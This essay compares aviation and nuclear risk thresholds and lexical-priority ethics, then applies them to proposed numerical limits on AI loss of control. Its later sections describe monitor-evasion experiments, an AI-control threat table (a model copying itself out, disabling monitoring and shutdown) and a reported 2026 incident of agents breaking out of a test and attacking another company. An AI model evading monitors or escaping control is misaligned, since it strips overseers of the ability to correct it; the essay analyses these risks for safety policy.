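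Temporary tolerance is therefore easiest to defend for a defect like the faulty capacitor, where engineers have seen several failures and understand most of the consequences. After a crash in a new type of aircraft, the regulator has more reason to ground the fleet until it knows whether the interim protection works. The FAA's draft moves in that direction by cutting the fleet guideline from three deaths to one when a second airline crash is possible. For an aircraft carrying 180 people, that would mean accepting a chance of a second crash of just under 1 per cent. The FAA could have estimated that the 737 MAX met this guideline if it had been optimistic enough about the pilots.

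## How far the rules put catastrophe first

Regulators let an airline fly an aircraft with a known defect until the repair deadline, so the airline can accept extra risk to keep its schedule. The priority regulators give to preventing catastrophe therefore has limits. Writing the main ways of choosing as formulas makes it easier to see where those limits lie.

### Three rules and one choice

For each design, let p be the expected number of catastrophic accidents over the life of the fleet, and let V be the monetary value of everything else about the design. Let L be the loss from one accident, and let t be the regulator's limit on p.

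- **Strict lexical priority:** choose the design with the lowest p, and compare V only if there is a tie.
- **Threshold rule:** among the designs with p no higher than t, choose the one with the highest V. Engineers call this chance-constrained optimisation.
- **Expected value:** choose the design with the highest V − p × L.

Suppose a manufacturer has two designs for a control system, and the fleet will fly 100 million hours. Each design has one catastrophic failure condition. Its probability is 0.2 per billion hours in design A, so p is 0.02, and 0.8 per billion hours in design B, so p is 0.08. But B is lighter and saves 100 million dollars in fuel. An accident costs 2 billion dollars. If the limit is exactly one in a billion per hour, t is 0.1.

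Strict lexical priority selects A, because 0.02 is less than 0.08. The threshold rule selects B, because both designs are within the limit and B is cheaper. Expected value selects A, because B saves 100 million dollars but adds 0.06 × 2 billion = 120 million dollars of expected loss. The next table uses different numbers for B.

| Version of the choice | B's rate per billion hours | Saving from B | Extra expected loss from B | Strict lexical | Threshold | Expected value |
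|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | $100 million | $120 million | A | B | A |
| Larger saving | 0.8 | $300 million | $120 million | A | B | B |
| B over the limit | 1.2 | $300 million | $200 million | A | A | B |

In the original version, expected value leads to the safer design, A, but the threshold rule leads to the more dangerous one, because a limit protects people only from risks above it. Nuclear regulators who also demand every reasonably practicable improvement would require A, because choosing it costs 100 million dollars and prevents a larger expected loss.

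Strict lexical priority has a different weakness. If A's p were 0.0200001 and B's were 0.02, the manufacturer would have to choose B, however much better A was in other ways. No engineer can estimate p that precisely, so estimation errors would often determine the choice.

If L is infinite, the expected-value formula cannot distinguish a small chance of catastrophe from a large one. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates this with a doctor who has three medicines that would cure a fatal disease. Their chances of causing a deadly reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the last one. Scoring deaths separately from everything else, and comparing that score first, correctly favours the last medicine.

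### Sorting the two regimes

The features of the two regimes differ in what, if anything, can outweigh them.

| Feature | Regime | What can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on catastrophic single failures | Aviation | Almost nothing: there are narrow exceptions for failures that any experienced engineer would rule out |
| One-in-a-billion limit on each catastrophic condition | Aviation | Not cost or better service, but the FAA may accept a result a few times higher |
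| Containment able to withstand a core melt | Nuclear | Not even a very low estimated frequency of melting |
| Practical elimination of a listed accident sequence | Nuclear | Nothing once it is on the list, but reasonably practicable mitigation can take it off |
| Further risk reduction after a design has met the threshold | Nuclear | Grossly disproportionate cost, under WENRA's approach |
| Improvements to existing reactors | Nuclear | Cost, with a stricter test in Europe than in the United States |
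| Immediate repair of a known defect | Aviation | Disruption, until a deadline |

The first four features are the closest to lexical priority. A manufacturer cannot win approval for an unsafe aircraft by promising cheaper fares, and it cannot offset a breach on one failure condition with extra safety on another. But an aircraft with a single catastrophic condition at five per billion hours would normally fail, while one with a hundred conditions at one per billion each would pass, although it would be 20 times as likely to crash. A rule that ranked preventing crashes above everything else would prefer the aircraft with the single condition.

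The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety added another rigid requirement. Applicants must now specifically limit the likelihood of two failures combining to cause a catastrophe when one of them may have stayed hidden for more than one flight. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that a hidden fault had left one failure away from catastrophe.

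Regulators took so long to adopt this rule that they were probably weighing the prevention of catastrophe against other concerns. A working group recommended consistent criteria for hidden failures in May 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024, 14 years after the recommendation. The delay was less dangerous because manufacturers were already inspecting for such failures as industry practice.

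Cost also influenced the wording. Almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's draft wanted it closer to the European text, because manufacturers would otherwise have to show compliance with two sets of requirements. The FAA revised the draft in that direction. It also included a regulatory evaluation, which compares a rule's costs and benefits. A manufacturer that cannot meet a standard may apply for an exemption, or for a finding that its design is equally safe by other means.

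Applicants mostly cannot trade safety for money, but the regulator does when it decides what to require of them. "Quasi-lexical" therefore describes the applicants' position fairly well but not the regulator's.

### What to do about small chances

Philosophers have met a similar problem with absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a theory can deal with acts that only might be of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argued that the problem affects any view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another, and he rejected the three answers he considered.

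If any chance of the forbidden outcome rules out an act, almost every act is wrong, including running a reactor or flying an aircraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that even driving a friend to the airport would be wrong, since the car might kill a pedestrian. Giving absolute priority to any chance of an outcome can also use up every resource. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. If any chance of a masterpiece also outweighs poverty relief, the donor must give everything to art schools.

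If only certainty counts, the prohibition almost never applies, because nobody is ever certain in advance that a reactor will melt.

The remaining answer is to set a risk threshold, as the nuclear and aviation industries both do. Acts above the threshold are forbidden, and the rest are open to ordinary trade-offs. The objection is that several permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one.

### How permitted risks add up

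In Jackson and Smith's example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The skiers may be murderers, whom the theory allows you to shoot, or they may be oblivious, in which case it absolutely forbids shooting them. If each has a chance p of being innocent, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is innocent is:

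1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and p, the chance that each skier is innocent, is 6 per cent. You may shoot either skier, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6 per cent. Judging each shot separately does not solve the problem, because it would allow two shots but forbid a single bullet that hit both skiers, which would have an 11.6 per cent chance of hitting an innocent person. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. A blog version of Huemer's argument, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, makes the same point about two convicted defendants. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, below a 5 per cent threshold, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 per cent.

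The risks from separate failure conditions add up in the same way. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of losing an aircraft to a system failure during the fleet's life. In a fleet that flies 100 million hours, one failure condition at the one-in-a-billion limit has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing an accident, which the regulator would accept, but two together have an 18 per cent chance.

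Huemer thinks this breaks a basic principle that if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, it should be acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interact, such as cutting two wires on a bomb when cutting either one would make it safe but cutting both would set it off. Two independent failure conditions do not interact like this, so the principle covers them.

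Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* presents the objection as a proof. He argues that a moral rule about risk should give a verdict in every case, allow some risky acts, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. No rule that judges each act only by its own risk can do all four, because a series of permitted acts can carry the same overall risk as a single forbidden one. He argues that other kinds of absolutism can avoid this problem, for example by comparing an act with the available alternatives. "Reasonably practicable" involves such a comparison, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on what else the designer could have done.

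### Dividing a risk into pieces

A threshold can also lead to different decisions depending on how someone divides up the outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, almost all of them headache cures but ten of them poisoned, and a person who ignores any chance below one in 5 million. If "handing over a poisoned pill" counts as one outcome, its chance is one in a million, and the person must take it seriously. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and the person may ignore them all. If each harmless pill also counts as a separate outcome, every possible result falls below the threshold and the method gives no answer.

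Aircraft analysts have the same freedom when they decide whether loss of control is one failure condition or twenty.

Smith's remedy is to use a second measure of risk to decide which outcomes may be ignored. It ranks outcomes by how much explanation they would need if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, such as sabotaged brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would need none, even if only one pill were poisoned, so nobody may ignore that outcome. Dividing an outcome into pieces does not make the pieces easier to ignore, because each piece needs no more explanation than the whole. Smith still weights the remaining outcomes by their probability.

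The ban on single failures works in much the same way. It depends on how many independent failures it takes to cause a catastrophe, however rare each one is. An aircraft with a hundred catastrophic conditions still satisfies the ban if each condition needs two failures. But the ban cannot replace the numerical limit, because a hundred such conditions are more dangerous than one.

### Capping the total

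The obvious reply to the adding-up problem is to limit the total risk. The Concorde standard limited the combined risk from all catastrophic conditions on an aircraft, and nuclear targets limit the combined risk from all accident sequences at a plant. Huemer objects that the problem returns on a larger scale. Even if courts convicted people only when their chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would exceed the threshold after millions of trials. If the limit covers all courts together, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If it covers each juror separately, two jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof because one had served before.

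The same question would arise for reactors. A reactor with a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large release has a 0.006 per cent chance over 60 years. If the world's regulators agreed on a total cap of 1 per cent, about 167 such reactors would use it up, and the world has about 400 reactors. Under a shared cap, Finland could be unable to approve a new reactor because of how many China had already built.

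This is less absurd for reactors than for juries. Governments already divide up some shared limits, such as fishing quotas, and a country downwind has good reason to care about the total risk. But somebody would have to allocate the allowance, and a country that came late to nuclear power would object if others had already used it up.

A different reply is to limit the risk to each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggested this in 2008 in answer to the skiers case. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because neither faces a risk above the threshold. The American health objectives for people living near a reactor are similar. The method still fails when several small risks fall on the same person, and Huemer gives a more striking counterexample. A soldier can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent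 civilian, or by letting a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, he must let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. A limit on individual risk therefore needs a second limit on the number of people harmed together, so it matters that the FAA's method for defects also measures the risk to the whole fleet.

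Some absolutists prohibit only intended harm. Huemer doubts that this restriction works even in war, and a prohibition limited in this way would not cover reactor accidents, because nobody intends a meltdown.

### Where the threshold comes from

Critics also ask why the limit should be 0.1 per cent and not 0.2. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. If you did promise, helping is the best possible outcome and going to the game is the worst. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50 per cent, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so no sensible person would choose the game. This shows that a threshold does not have to be arbitrary, but a derivation of 50 per cent does not support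 a limit of one in a billion.

Another derivation puts a ceiling on how much ordinary benefits can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can add at most 100 points, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be:

largest acceptable risk = ceiling on benefits / loss = 100 / 1,000

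This produces a threshold from ordinary expected-value arithmetic. But additional benefits count for less and less as the total approaches the ceiling, so helping the millionth person matters less than helping the first. Martin Smith considers this a serious drawback.

Aviation regulators used neither derivation. They set their limit by convention, based on a past accident rate. Huemer's argument therefore damages their position less than an absolutist's, because they don't have to claim that a catastrophe outweighs any amount of good. The argument does undermine any defense of the one-in-a-billion limit on the grounds that no benefit could justify a crash.

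### A hundred deaths or a thousand

A convention still needs boundaries. The FAA's limit is a hundred times stricter for "catastrophic" failures than for "hazardous" ones, but it is the same for all catastrophic failures, however many people would die.

| Deaths if the condition occurs | Class | Limit per flight hour | Expected deaths per billion hours at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
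| 2 | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 2 |
| 100 | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 100 |
| 1,000 (a crash into a crowded building) | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |

Going from one death to two cuts the permitted expected toll by a factor of 50, and going from two to 1,000 raises it by a factor of 500. A manufacturer therefore gains a great deal by arguing that a failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic, but gets no credit under this rule for making a catastrophic failure less deadly. Practical elimination also relies on a single threshold. A release that local emergency measures can barely contain falls below it, and releases above it fall into the same category whether they would empty a town or a city.

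The rules ignore the size of a catastrophe because they count events, not because they use lexical priority. Martin Smith's scheme also uses lexical priority, yet two deaths score worse than one on the scale that comes first. A regulator could correct the rules by lowering the permitted frequency as the death toll rises, but applicants would then have to estimate the toll, which depends on where the aircraft comes down or which way the wind carries the release.

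### Weighing everything, and the case against it

Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite priority. If an outcome that is sure to happen provides a reason of weight W, a probability p of that outcome provides a reason of weight p × W. W can be very large, so preventing a catastrophe would still override most other goals. The weight rises steadily with the probability, without a sudden jump at any threshold. Ten equal small risks count for ten times as much as one, and how an analyst divides up the outcomes makes no difference.

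The critic can add that firm limits waste money that could save lives elsewhere. Suppose a type of business jet will fly 5 million hours with ten people on board, and one of its failure conditions has a probability of five per billion hours. Reducing that to one per billion costs 20 million dollars and would prevent an expected 0.02 accidents, or 0.2 deaths. If better runway lighting saves one life per 5 million dollars, the same money would save four people.

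As arithmetic this is hard to fault, although nothing guarantees that a manufacturer excused from the redesign would spend the money on runway lights.

The best defence of firm rules accepts much of the critic's theory about expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a standard for what is right from a procedure for deciding what to do. Even if the right choice is always the one with the highest expected value, people who try to calculate it each time may choose worse than people who follow a simpler rule. The encyclopedia also notes that a procedure's long-term effects may be easier to predict when people use it repeatedly than when they use it once.

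A regulator decides many cases, and the applicant supplies most of the numbers. In the original choice between designs A and B, expected value narrowly favoured A. It would favour B if the manufacturer reported B's failure rate as 0.65 per billion hours instead of 0.8, which would cut B's extra expected loss from 120 million dollars to 90 million. It would also favour B if the manufacturer put the cost of an accident at 1.6 billion dollars instead of 2 billion, or overstated the fuel savings by a quarter. These errors are all far smaller than the one in the predicted failure rate of the Boeing 787's batteries, which was too low by a factor of nearly 400.

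Under a threshold rule, the cost of an accident and the fuel savings don't affect whether B is acceptable, so the manufacturer can't win approval by skewing those estimates. The failure rate still matters, and a manufacturer whose true figure was 1.2 per billion would need to understate it by only a sixth to meet the limit. A limit therefore protects against biased estimates of costs and benefits much better than against biased estimates of risk. The features that protect against biased risk estimates are the ones that need no probability, namely the ban on single failures and a containment built on the assumption that the core melts.

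Even these rules can fail when someone decides whether they apply. Boeing classified MCAS failures as "major" rather than catastrophic, so the ban didn't cover MCAS and Boeing never had to argue that the system was worth a small chance of a crash.

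## Proposals for numerical limits on AI loss of control

Several AI researchers want developers to meet a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, as reactor designers and aircraft manufacturers do. The figures they cite range from three in 100,000 for a single decision to one in a billion per year for the whole world. Current AI rules and company policies mostly limit what a model can do, without setting a limit on the probability of disaster.

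### Computing power, capability or risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that a limit could apply to. The first is the computing power used to train a model, which is the easiest to measure but a very poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses this measure, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is capability, such as whether a model can give usable instructions for making a biological weapon. The third is risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is what matters, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Only a limit on risk would resemble the nuclear and aviation limits.

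One review of limits in other industries did not propose a number for AI. Copying a limit from another industry would not be simple. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the review reports acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Many regulators cap the risk of death for any one person at one in a million per year. If a loss of control killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the chance of the catastrophe, so this cap would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. A Dutch nuclear rule is much stricter about large accidents because it lowers the permitted frequency with the square of the death toll. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would permit a frequency of about one in 64 billion trillion per year, a limit nobody could use.

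Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit mainly to set capability limits. Suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-10,000 chance per year of some harm. Analysts estimate that a model with a certain hacking skill would raise the chance to one in 2,000 without safeguards and one in 50,000 with them. The developer then tests for that skill and adds the safeguards if the model has it. Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

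Later work has not settled on a figure either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) considered which risks nobody should accept. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, models cyber risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Its case study is phishing, which happens constantly and so leaves plenty of data, but loss of control has no comparable record.

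### Russell's comparison with meltdowns

The best-known number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

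The same article lists technology executives' guesses at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe: 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. None of the guesses has a time period, while Russell's limits seem to be annual. Spread over a century, a 10 per cent chance is about one in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times one of his limits and a million times the other. Spread over ten years, it is about one in 100 per year, and both multiples are ten times larger.

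Russell's nuclear figure is also stricter than the ones regulators use. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is a thousand times higher. Koch, a columnist for The New World, reports Russell's meltdown figure as one in a million.

The two figures may also differ in scope. If the meltdown figure applies to each reactor, the world's 400 or so reactors would together have a one-in-25,000 chance of a meltdown per year. The extinction limit covers the whole world, so it would be 4,000 to 40,000 times stricter than the worldwide meltdown risk, rather than ten to a hundred times.

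These problems weaken Russell's proposed limit more than his conclusion that the risk is too high. If he had started from the NRC's benchmark and again asked for extinction to be ten to a hundred times less likely, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. A risk of one in 1,000 would still be at least a hundred times too high. The risk estimate is a weaker premise than the limit, because the executives' percentages are personal guesses.

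### Compton's odds

According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. His precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, later said that he had set a limit on the odds.

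Accounts of Compton's limit differ by up to a factor of 90. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck in which the story appeared. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been above about three in a million. The Guardian gives one in three million, as does Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

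The physicists' confidence may have had little to do with the number. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, told Scientific American that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Inside Science also quotes a technical analysis which concluded that energy losses would make a chain reaction in air "impossible". The IAEA prefers this kind of proof, based on the laws of nature, for reactors. It needs no limit on probability, but AI developers have no equivalent physical law on which to base one.

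Buck also reports that Compton said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that gives survival absolute priority over every other goal, yet his limit allowed a chance of extinction of up to three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Tegmark told The Guardian that his calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure probably comes from experiments by Engels and colleagues, who had language models play four games in which one model tried to deceive or evade another that was monitoring it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. They then used the results to estimate how well people could control a strong AI through a chain of monitors,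 in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. For an AI 400 points above the first monitor, they estimated that the chain would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in a role-played escape and 51.7 per cent in a debate game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These are success rates from simple games in which the researchers had told the models to deceive. The researchers write that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that their method would estimate the real risk only if the tests were more realistic.

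The paper also misstates the rules it uses as precedents. It says that the United States requires a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year, but that figure is a benchmark, not a requirement. It gives one in 100,000 per hour as the required fatality rate for aircraft, citing a government progress report instead of the certification rules. Boeing counted three fatal commercial jet accidents in 2025, but a rate of one per 100,000 hours would have produced about 780.

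### What existing rules measure

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each risk the code names, including loss of control, a developer has to define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer may add risk estimates to the definition but does not have to.

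The *Code of Practice* separately requires the developer to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Each estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The developer must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has fixed the problem, and may have to restrict or recall the model.

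Here the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas the FAA sets the limit for every aircraft manufacturer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer must at least choose its limit in advance, so it cannot relax that limit when a release is due.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability, estimated risk or other factors. According to Koessler and colleagues, the companies that had published policies by then defined theirs by capability, and mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster without asking how likely that was.

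xAI's framework does include numbers for severity. It is concerned with requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it no credit on the criterion for a fully quantitative limit, because the framework does not attach a probability to "non-trivial". One reader could take the phrase to mean one in 100 and another one in a million.

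| Document | What the threshold measures | Acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Capability tiers that the developer defines | None required |
| Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as of mid-2024 | Capability levels, for example in cyberattacks or autonomous action | None |
| xAI's framework, as assessed in December 2025 | Deaths and damage from malicious use | "Non-trivial", undefined |

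### One cap, several units

Anyone applying a frequency limit must first decide what it applies to. The next table assumes that ten developers each run five models, and that 10 million copies of those models are working at any moment. These numbers are made up. The third column divides Russell's looser limit equally among the developers, models or copies. The last column shows the result if each of these gets the whole limit instead.

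| Limit applies to | How many | Equal share of a world cap of 1 in 100 million per year | Expected catastrophes if each gets the whole cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 1 | 1 in 100 million per year | One in 100 million years |
| Each developer | 10 | 1 in a billion per year | One in 10 million years |
| Each model | 50 | 1 in 5 billion per year | One in 2 million years |
| Each running copy | 10 million | 1 in a million billion per year | One in 10 years |

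Aviation's limit would also be too loose if applied to each copy of an AI. The 10 million copies would run for a combined 87.6 billion hours a year, so at one catastrophe per billion hours they would cause about 88 catastrophes a year. To stay within the world cap, the limit per copy would have to be about one in 9 billion billion per hour.

An hourly limit makes sense for aircraft because each hour brings new chances for parts to fail. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so the risks they pose are not independent. Koessler and colleagues think much of the danger comes from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A limit on each decision, like Compton's, would suit such decisions better.

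But decisions recur. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance that people still have control after n occasions, each with a probability p of losing it for good:

chance of keeping control = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is three in a million, the chance falls to 50 per cent after about 231,000 occasions. That takes 231,000 years if the occasions are annual, 26 years if they are hourly, and less than three days if they happen every second. Reducing the number of occasions therefore helps as much as making each one safer.

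The period for counting harm also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but admit that it would miss slower harms. For example, a 12-month limit would not cover an AI system that took three years to get out of control.

They also warn about how developers account for their rivals' risks. Suppose six developers each run a system with an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Any five of the systems together create a 67 per cent chance, and all six create a 74 per cent chance, so each developer could report that it adds less than 7 percentage points. A limit on added risk would therefore be easiest to meet when all the other developers were reckless.

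### Repeating aviation's derivation

British regulators combined three numbers to reach one in a billion. For AI, all three are missing.

| Step | Aviation | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate to start from | About 1 in a million flight hours | No such catastrophe has happened |
| Share due to the system | About a tenth, from past accidents | No accidents to sort by cause |
| Number of failure conditions | 100, an assumption | Nobody has a complete list |

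A short period without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out almost four years ago, and by the method used earlier for failure-free testing, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about three every four years. The record also comes from models weaker than those that cause most concern. Near misses could provide more data, but someone would still have to estimate how many would have become catastrophes.

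One alternative is to start from a natural risk. Koch compares an extinction risk of one in 100 million with the risk from an asteroid. Using this as the first factor and copying the other two from aviation gives:

1/100,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000,000 per year

Only the first factor refers to anything that people have studied, so the result is less precise than it looks. In aviation, the tenth was the share of crashes caused by aircraft systems. AI does not cause asteroid impacts, so here the tenth could only be a decision about how much extra risk to allow. The 100 is also arbitrary. If there were 10,000 ways to lose control of an AI system, the limit for each would be a hundred times lower. A regulator could avoid this last division by capping the total risk, as nuclear regulators do, but would then need an estimate that covers every route to disaster.

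Koessler and colleagues describe another method, used by shipping regulators. The regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. To use made-up numbers, if airlines earn 1 trillion dollars a year and 200 people die, the ratio is 5 billion dollars per death. At that ratio, an AI industry that earned 500 billion dollars a year would be allowed 100 expected deaths a year. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, its permitted probability would be one in 80 million per year.

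This happens to be close to Russell's range, but it would be a poor basis for a rule. The permitted chance of extinction would double whenever the industry's revenue doubled. Revenue also excludes many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific advances, and the death count doesn't include everyone who would never be born.

### Whether a number helps if nobody can measure the risk

Critics can object that a limit nobody can check will mislead people. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates, and that a formal calculation could make those estimates look more credible than they are.

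A company could greatly understate the probability of a loss of control with only a little dishonesty at each step of the estimate. Suppose it divides a loss of control into five steps, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and then avoiding detection, and multiplies their probabilities. If it understates each by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 243. Multiplying also assumes that each probability was estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. An AI system capable enough to complete the first step is more likely to complete the second, so separate estimates that ignore this will make the total too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step, which makes it harder to aim for a particular total but does not remove this error.

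The main reply is that a limit shifts the burden of proof to developers. Russell argued in a statement to the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. The lack of a reliable estimate would then count against releasing a model, whereas without such a duty a company can release a model as long as nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV.

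Applied strictly, this limit would probably stop the most advanced AI development altogether, because no amount of testing could demonstrate a risk as low as one in 100 million per year. Russell may well accept that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But governments considering a limit this strict should know that it would have much the same effect as a ban, which they could instead pass openly.

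Tegmark makes a less demanding proposal, in which companies calculate the risk themselves. He hopes that agreement among several of them would create the "political will" for global safety rules. But companies that want to release their models all benefit from low estimates, so their agreement would be weak evidence unless outsiders could check the calculations.

The limit is more useful for rejecting a case than for accepting one. If a company's own chief executive puts the risk at 10 per cent, a regulator can see without a precise measurement that the company fails every limit proposed here. A claim of one in a billion is harder to judge, because it could rest on a sound argument or on five optimistic guesses multiplied together. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates to check such claims, which would require staff who understand the models about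 as well as the developers do.

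## What practically eliminating AI loss of control would require of developers

Practical elimination begins with a list of accidents to rule out, rather than with a frequency, which nobody can measure for AI. No regulator applies this nuclear procedure to AI, but a developer could follow the same steps, and the events of 2026 suggest which ones it would struggle to complete.

### The equivalent of a large release

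For AI, the equivalent of a large release would be a loss of control that people cannot end with limited measures, such as shutting down one data centre, cancelling compromised passwords and rebuilding the affected computers. The equivalent of an early release would be serious harm that happens before anyone can take those measures.

Developers use other definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the categories of "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk in Californian and European law, and xAI's framework counts deaths and damage. A definition based on the response would sometimes give a different answer, because it would count an AI system that had spread to thousands of outside computers, and that nobody could remove, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

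The best-known incident of 2026 does not meet this definition. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In nuclear terms, the containment failed, but the release was not large, because the attack ended and the two companies could investigate it.

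### Listing the ways to lose control

In the top-down search, a developer would ask what could stop people from regaining control. In the bottom-up search, it would go through each stage of a model's life and ask how a failure there could grow. Nuclear designers have to include the refuelling stage, when the containment may be open. For AI, the equivalents are training and testing, when developers give a model new tools and sometimes switch off its safeguards to measure what it can do. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that companies' earlier safety frameworks had focused on finished models.

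| Illustrative sequence | Closest nuclear equivalent | Could people limit the harm afterwards? | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into another company's computers | A release that local measures can handle | Usually, by stopping the agent and repairing the damage | Show that the response works |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there | A route around the containment | Perhaps not, once the copies have spread | Practically eliminate it |
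| A model that runs its developer's security disables monitoring and shutdown | Rupture of the reactor vessel | No, because the same event removes the means of response | Practically eliminate it |
| AI systems do most AI research, and people gradually lose the ability to check it | Slow failure of the containment | Only while somebody can still notice and intervene | Mitigate it early, or practically eliminate it |

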